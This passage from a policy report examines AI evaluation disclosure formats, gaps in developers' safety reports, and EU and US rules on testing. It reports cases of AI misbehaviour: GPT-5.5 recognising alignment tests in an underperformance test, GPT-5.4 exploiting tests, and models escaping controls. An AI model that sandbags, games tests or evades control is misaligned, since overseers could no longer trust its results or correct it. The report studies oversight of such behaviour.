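| Every Eval Ever | The scores and settings of a run | Evaluators, partly by automatic conversion | Supplies run data to Evaluation Cards |
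| Evaluation Cards | The public record on a model or benchmark | Software | A working site with about 102,000 results |

The formats differ enough to be used together. A developer could use STREAM for the tests behind a safety decision, link to a factsheet for each benchmark and export the raw results to Every Eval Ever. EvalCards overlaps most with STREAM, since developers use both to describe how they tested a model, but EvalCards covers many more kinds of test in much less depth. The sample cards have no columns for the number of questions, the number of runs or the margin of error, so the biology developer could complete one and still leave out most of what readers need.

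Evaluation Cards is the most useful of these for comparing published scores. It replaces a claim such as "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" with a full path showing that the score is the accuracy on one part of a 500-problem version of the benchmark. It also flags missing settings, thin documentation, results that come only from the developer, and scores that differ between sources. Policymakers can read these warnings in plain language, and researchers can open the details.

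It is hard to tell how many organisations have adopted any of these formats. Evaluation Cards includes results from 30 organisations, but the software collects some of these results from public leaderboards, so an organisation can be included without having adopted any format.

### What developers disclose in practice

Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For most tests, two analysts graded the report separately, and all three authors then settled any disagreements. They sent their grades to the companies for comment.

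OpenAI's best-documented test at least partly satisfied 11 of the 20 applicable criteria, compared with 11 of 23 for Anthropic's and 5 of 19 for Google DeepMind's. On versions of the same virology test, only Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals, and only OpenAI and Anthropic gave a human baseline. Across the three reports, 16 of the 23 criteria were each at least partly satisfied by at least one test, so a company could improve a lot by adopting its rivals' practices.

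No report even partly satisfied the other seven. None included a sample question, a full account of elicitation or a concrete statement of which results would have changed the conclusion. Anthropic, for instance, used a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons, and readers of its report couldn't tell whether these tested recall of facts or the ability to plan.

A typical industry report would probably have received lower grades, since Reed and colleagues chose reports that were among the most detailed of their time. All three reports came out before STREAM, so we can't use these grades to judge whether the standard has changed anything.

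The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared a wider group of developers that July. It rated the level of detail on chemical and biological tests as high for Anthropic and moderate for Google DeepMind, and found no such tests reported for DeepSeek's R1. In a November edition covering eight developers, the institute noted that Anthropic had run its final safety tests on the version it released, but had not tested for chemical risks. Outsiders can spot gaps like this only when a developer describes its testing.

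More detail wouldn't fix every weakness. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic usually fail to explain why their models' results, which often look strong, are evidence of safety. It also says the companies don't elicit their models' full abilities and share too little for outsiders to judge how much this matters. STREAM's criteria on thresholds and on what would have changed the conclusion address the first complaint.

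Ordinary capability results have similar gaps. Dhar and colleagues tried to complete their cards for three models using public documents:

- For OLMo 2 7B, an open model, they often had to search other papers to find out which metric a score used. The developers reported safety as one average over six datasets, 80.6, which could hide a poor result on any of them.
- For Qwen3-4B, the developer advertised training in 119 languages without clearly stating which ones it had tested. By looking up the benchmarks, the researchers worked out that the tests covered 63. They found no safety results.
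- For Gemini 2.0 Flash, they could not establish the metric or the prompting method for any of 13 benchmark scores. Google mentioned an internal safety review but gave no findings.

Three models are too few to represent the industry, and the researchers may have missed some documents. Their format has one column for scores obtained without worked examples in the prompt and another for scores obtained by other methods. When they couldn't tell which method a developer had used, they put the score in the second column, where a reader could mistake their guess for a fact.

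The audit by Reuel and colleagues is much larger, with results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. At least one basic setting was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. The temperature was missing for 93.9% and the token limit for 95.6%. When both the developer and an outsider had tested a model on the same benchmark, outsiders reported 16.6% of the basic settings on average and developers reported none. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result.

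These figures describe the records the software collected, which may omit details in the original papers. This is a serious problem for another of the audit's findings, that the median benchmark had only 10.7% of the desired documentation. The software takes much of this documentation from automatically written benchmark cards, but it had matching cards for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks. The median therefore probably reflects missing cards as much as missing documentation.

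In 94 of 181 groups where several organisations had reported comparable scores, the scores differed by more than the audit's 5% threshold. Some of these differences may come from different prompts or harnesses. Others may be due to chance, because the threshold doesn't account for sampling error.

### Reasons to withhold information

The most serious objection to fuller reporting is that it could help someone build a weapon. STREAM lets developers redact dangerous details, and they keep full credit if they share the details with an independent body that confirms the relevant facts in the report. A sample question can still show how hard a test is without the pathogen's name and the key steps. Much of what developers leave out, such as confidence intervals, is harmless to publish.

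Publishing questions can also spoil a test, but STREAM asks developers to publish only one. If a developer published one of 33 private questions and later models memorised it, their scores would rise by at most three percentage points. The evaluator could prevent this by excluding the published question from later scores.

Commercial secrecy is harder to deal with. A company may have spent months on a harness that gives it an advantage, and McCaslin and colleagues don't ask it to reveal proprietary methods. The company can still report how many people worked on elicitation, for how long, and what kinds of tools the model had. But outsiders can't tell whether a company is protecting a valuable method or hiding a weak test, so an independent reviewer should also have to confirm any claim of secrecy.

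Detailed disclosure also takes time, and safety teams often write their reports under pressure from a release date. When McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers, they found that a few sentences were enough for many criteria. The time may still add up, since a report with ten tests could need about 200 separate answers. Reuel and colleagues argue that forms duplicate work teams have already done for their system cards, and that developers have rarely adopted such forms. They propose extracting the information automatically instead, but this works only if someone has recorded it.

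The harness should log the model version, settings, budget and number of runs, while people write the parts that need judgement, such as the threat model and the limits of the conclusion. It would also help to know which details readers use. Dhar and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown their format to be useful, and want studies that measure how much effort a card takes to write and how well readers understand it.

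A checklist can also encourage box-ticking. To prevent this, McCaslin and colleagues replaced vague prompts with concrete ones. For example, they ask whether anybody independently reviewed the answer key, instead of asking how the developer made the test. This makes empty answers easier to spot, but a developer could still lie, or perfectly document an easy or irrelevant test. Volkswagen, one of the cautionary examples in the STREAM paper, manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars, and a more detailed form would not have stopped it. So someone outside the developer's company has to be able to check the evidence.

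### Different access for different readers

Graded disclosure allows such checks without making everything public. The public report contains the score, its uncertainty, the test conditions, the baseline, a redacted sample question and the conclusion. A trusted reviewer, such as a government AI institute, also gets the full questions, the answer key, the prompts and the transcripts, under a confidentiality agreement. The reviewer then writes a statement, which the developer includes in the public report.

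The virology developer could let an institute examine its 240 questions without showing any dangerous ones to the public. If the institute's experts check 20 random questions and find no faults, they can be fairly confident that fewer than about 14% of the questions are faulty. If they check 60 and find none, the limit falls to about 5%. They could also check a random sample of transcripts for cheating and refusals, and rerun part of the test to see whether they get a similar score.

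The reviewer's statement should list what the reviewer saw, what it checked, how long it had and whether it agrees with the developer's conclusion. Without these details, "An independent institute reviewed our methods" could describe a week of testing or an hour's phone call. The statement should also disclose whether the developer paid for the review, chose the sample or could change the wording, because a reviewer that depends on the developer for money or future access has a reason to be lenient.

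## Who requires rigorous evaluations, and who checks them?

When Paskov and colleagues wrote in 2024, the EU was the only jurisdiction that could require evaluations of general-purpose AI models. Three American states have since passed laws that touch on such evaluations. Most of the detailed advice on method is still voluntary.

| Instrument | Status | What it asks about evaluations |
| --- | --- | --- |
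| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Binding since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 | Developers must evaluate models with systemic risk using state-of-the-art methods |
| EU Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter | Voluntary way to comply with Article 55 | Rigour, elicitation, qualified staff and outside testing |
| California, SB 53 | Binding since January 2026 | Large developers publish their approach and summarise the results |
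| New York, RAISE Act | Binding from 1 January 2027 | Largely the same as California |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Audit duty from 2028 | Annual audits |
| NIST's and NAAIMES's guides | Voluntary | Detailed advice on benchmarks and statistics |

### What the EU requires

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", as quoted in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*. Providers must also attack their own models to find weaknesses, and document the results. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*. But the article doesn't name any protocols, and no agreed ones existed for most systemic risks.

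The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the European Commission, is meant to fill that gap. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part. Appendix 3 requires "high scientific and technical rigour", which the chapter defines as internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Paskov and colleagues had proposed these three qualities, with similar definitions, along with a fourth, portability, which the chapter's definition leaves out.

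The chapter gives examples of how a provider might demonstrate each quality. For internal validity, a provider could use large enough samples, measure statistical power, keep test data out of training, repeat runs under varied conditions, and read transcripts closely. For external validity, it could document how the test environment differs from the real world. For reproducibility, it could have outsiders repeat the test, or share its data and code securely with the AI Office.

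These are good examples, but a provider doesn't have to follow any particular one. The chapter sets no minimum number of questions or minimum statistical power, and Appendix 3 doesn't mention preregistration. One provider could test a model with 50 questions and another with 1,000, and both could claim that their sample was large enough. The AI Office would have to argue each case separately.

The rules on elicitation are more specific. Evaluators must draw out a model's abilities at least as skilfully as the criminals who might misuse it could, and must give it the tools and harness that ordinary users are expected to have. They must also minimise the risk that the model deliberately underperforms. A company that tested a model's hacking skills with one plain prompt would clearly not meet these rules.

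Evaluation teams need technical skill and knowledge of the risk they are evaluating. Suggested qualifications include a PhD or equivalent experience, having developed a widely used evaluation method, or three years of work in a relevant field. Teams should also get enough computing power, engineering help to fix bugs and refusals that lower scores, and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards.

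Appendix 3 applies to the full risk assessment a provider carries out before putting a model on the market. Lighter tests during development don't have to meet it. This seems reasonable, since developers run these tests often and use them mainly to decide when to look more closely.

A larger exception exempts models from outside evaluation if they are "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. One condition is that the new model scores no higher than the old one on relevant benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. Providers could therefore benefit from running small tests, which often miss real increases. The chapter instructs providers to add a safety margin for measurement error, but it doesn't require a non-inferiority test.

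### What signing means

In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta declined to sign in 2025, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The first list contained no Chinese companies, according to TechInformed, and DeepSeek and Alibaba were still absent in September 2026.

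A company can show that it complies with the AI Act by signing the Code and following it, but signing alone is not enough. The European Commission and the member states' AI Board have confirmed that the Code is adequate for this purpose. Companies that don't sign have the same legal duties but must show that they comply in other ways, as the Commission's *General FAQ* explains. Bertuzzi reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

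For each model, signatories give the AI Office a report with all the relevant evaluation results. They must explain how they ran and scored each test, how they elicited the model's abilities, and how the scores compare with any human baseline. They must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. If a model cheated in 10% of its runs, five random transcripts would show no cheating 59% of the time, compared with about 0.5% of the time for fifty.

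The report is normally due by the time the model goes on the market. If the AI Office thinks a company is acting in good faith, the company can send an interim report first and the full report up to 15 business days late. The interim report has to justify the release but doesn't have to include the evaluation details. The regulator may therefore be unable to check the evidence until three weeks after release. The public may see only a summary, and the Code doesn't require one unless it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk.

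### How the Commission has used its powers

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to request documents, run its own evaluations, demand corrections and issue fines (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. A panel of 60 independent experts supports the work, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*.

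The European Commission sent its first formal requests for information under the EU AI Act in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, and Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. One set covered safety, security, monitoring after release and independent outside evaluations. The Commission didn't name the recipients. It can fine a company for an incorrect or misleading answer, and it can conduct its own evaluation of the model if the answers are insufficient.

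In September the Commission said it was building secure test environments to examine the most advanced models without relying on companies' accounts, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), which cites the technology site Heise. In November it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent incidents in which their models had escaped controls, as Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. The questions covered how the companies had changed their risk assessments and reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

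These are all requests for information. The Commission doesn't appear to have announced an evaluation of its own or a fine over a poor evaluation, so nobody yet knows how strictly it will interpret "large enough sample sizes".

### The United States

California's SB 53 requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework that explains how they test for catastrophic risks, use outside assessors, and take account of national and international standards. When they release a new model, they must summarise their risk assessments and say how much outside assessors were involved. New York's RAISE Act largely follows this approach. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual audits from 2028.

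None of the three appears to set a standard for evaluation methods. California's law requires developers to describe their approach, but doesn't specify how many questions a test needs or whether the score needs a margin of error. It forbids false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer would be in more trouble for inventing a result than for running a weak test and describing it honestly. Audits could help, but if auditors only check that a company followed its own framework, a company with an undemanding framework would pass.

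At the federal level, NIST publishes its evaluation guides for voluntary use. NIST's AI testing centre began as the AI Safety Institute, later became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and in autumn 2026 became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It tests models but isn't a regulator. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed in May to let the centre assess models before and after release. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, and developers often supplied versions with reduced safeguards or none.

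### Formal standards

Under Article 55, the Code is meant to serve until there is a harmonised European standard. Companies that follow such a technical standard are legally presumed to comply. CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies, have a joint committee on AI, but the Commission has asked them for standards on high-risk AI systems, such as software for hiring or credit decisions. The EU has postponed most of the rules for those systems to December 2027, partly because the standards weren't ready. There appears to be no harmonised standard for evaluating GPAI models, and one could take a long time to arrive.

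The international standards bodies ISO and IEC also have a joint committee on AI. Its best-known standard, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how an organisation manages AI. A certificate shows that a company has suitable processes, but not that any particular test was sound. The committee has been working on ISO/IEC 42119, a series about testing AI systems. Paskov and colleagues point out that CEN and ISO have a cooperation agreement, so a European standard could later become an international one.

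### How outside checking works

The Code requires providers to test each new model for systemic risks themselves and to have independent outsiders evaluate it too. Apart from the exception for similarly safe models, a provider can skip the outside evaluation only if it searched early and couldn't find anyone qualified, for example after a public call lasting 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

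Outside evaluators can miss a lot if they see only a model's answers. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave GPT-5.5 a reason to underperform by suggesting that high scores might block its release. The model still answered correctly. OpenAI let Apollo read the model's reasoning, which showed at least moderate signs of recognising an alignment test in 52% of these samples and in none of the control samples. The correct answers are therefore weaker evidence of how the model would behave if it didn't suspect a test. METR has had similar access since GPT-5. When it reviewed GPT-5.4's successes by hand and excluded those that came from exploiting the test, its estimate of the model's time horizon fell from about 13 hours to about 6.

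Outside evaluators also need protection from the developer. Under the Code, a developer may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of the evaluators' tests without permission. Otherwise it could collect their private test questions and train its next model on them.

Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. That is enough time to run a benchmark and do some elicitation work, but the eight-week laboratory trial lasted twice as long, not counting recruitment and analysis.

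An independent evaluator must have no financial dependence on the company, but the Code doesn't specify who should pay for tests before release. A strict reading would rule out a firm that depends on one developer's fees, yet the Code sets no limit on the share of income from one client. For research after release, companies must give a suitable number of independent evaluators free access, but the evaluators still have to fund their own staff. Government institutes avoid the problem of fees, but those without legal powers depend on companies' goodwill for access. The taskforce that Paskov and colleagues proposed would also set rules of conduct for outside evaluators, much as a US board does for company auditors.

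The Code gives fairly strong publication rights to evaluators who study a model after release. If they follow certain rules, such as not misusing personal data, the company can't retaliate against them. It also can't delay their findings for more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases, such as when publication would make an attack easier. Evaluators who test a model before release have weaker rights. Their reports go to the AI Office, and they should control publication, but only as far as existing confidentiality agreements allow. A company could therefore restrict publication by negotiating a strict agreement beforehand. Pre-release evaluators seem to need the stronger rights, since their results are the ones that bear on the decision to release.

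### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to accept embedded evaluators and committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. The European Commission's *Call for participants* describes embedded evaluation as giving qualified outsiders "employee-like access" to a company's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period.

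Embedded evaluators could see things that evaluators can't see in a four-week test, such as incident records and models that a company uses internally but never releases. They could also check whether a company chose its thresholds before it saw the results. But evaluators who spend months beside a company's staff may come to share the staff's views, and may not want to lose their position there.

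The public follow-up seems to be mostly discussion of terms. Apollo Research has published principles for embedded evaluations, the AI Evaluator Forum has published minimum conditions, and GovAI, a research organisation, has written a white paper. On 27 November the Commission announced an online workshop for January 2027. Its open questions include whether evaluators should see training data, whether they should stay continuously or visit periodically, who settles disputes about scope, and on what grounds a company may delay or redact a report. It also raises rotation and cooling-off periods as ways to protect evaluators' independence. Until a company publishes its answers, outsiders can't tell how much access its "embedded" evaluators have, or for how long.

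### Is it too early for standards?

Paskov and colleagues warned against rigid standards but still wanted ones that experts would update regularly. NIST is similarly cautious, describing consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge". Meta objected more broadly that the EU Code was too restrictive, which is a complaint about regulation as much as about immature methods.

Others think delay is the greater danger. In an open letter that Uuk describes, three AI policy organisations (The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain) and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to enforce the AI Act and the Code in full. They argue that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations, and that the EU needs the capacity to verify claims such as evaluation results. The Code's chairs also favoured acting first and revising later. They proposed regular reviews,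 such as every two years, with continuing guidance from the AI Office and emergency updates in rare cases.

The history of SWE-bench Verified supports the cautious side. If a regulator had made it the compulsory test of coding ability in 2024, developers might still be reporting scores on a benchmark that OpenAI has since abandoned as unreliable. But a rule that developers must report the number of tasks, the harness and the margin of error would have been as useful in 2026 as in 2024. OpenAI wants roughly this kind of standard, which would require evaluators to state the claim, the system tested, the budget, the elicitation methods and the checks for cheating and contamination, without prescribing a particular harness. OpenAI would be subject to these standards, so it has an interest in keeping them flexible, but the proposal is sound as far as it goes.

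A company can comply with disclosure rules by running a poor test and describing it accurately. The Code deals with this by requiring the "state of the art", which it defines as going beyond the practices that providers already accept. The requirement rises as methods improve, so it doesn't lock in any one method. But somebody has to judge, for each model, what the state of the art was and whether the company reached it. That takes experts who could earn far more at the companies they would be checking. The Code's chairs wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people, with higher pay and faster hiring.
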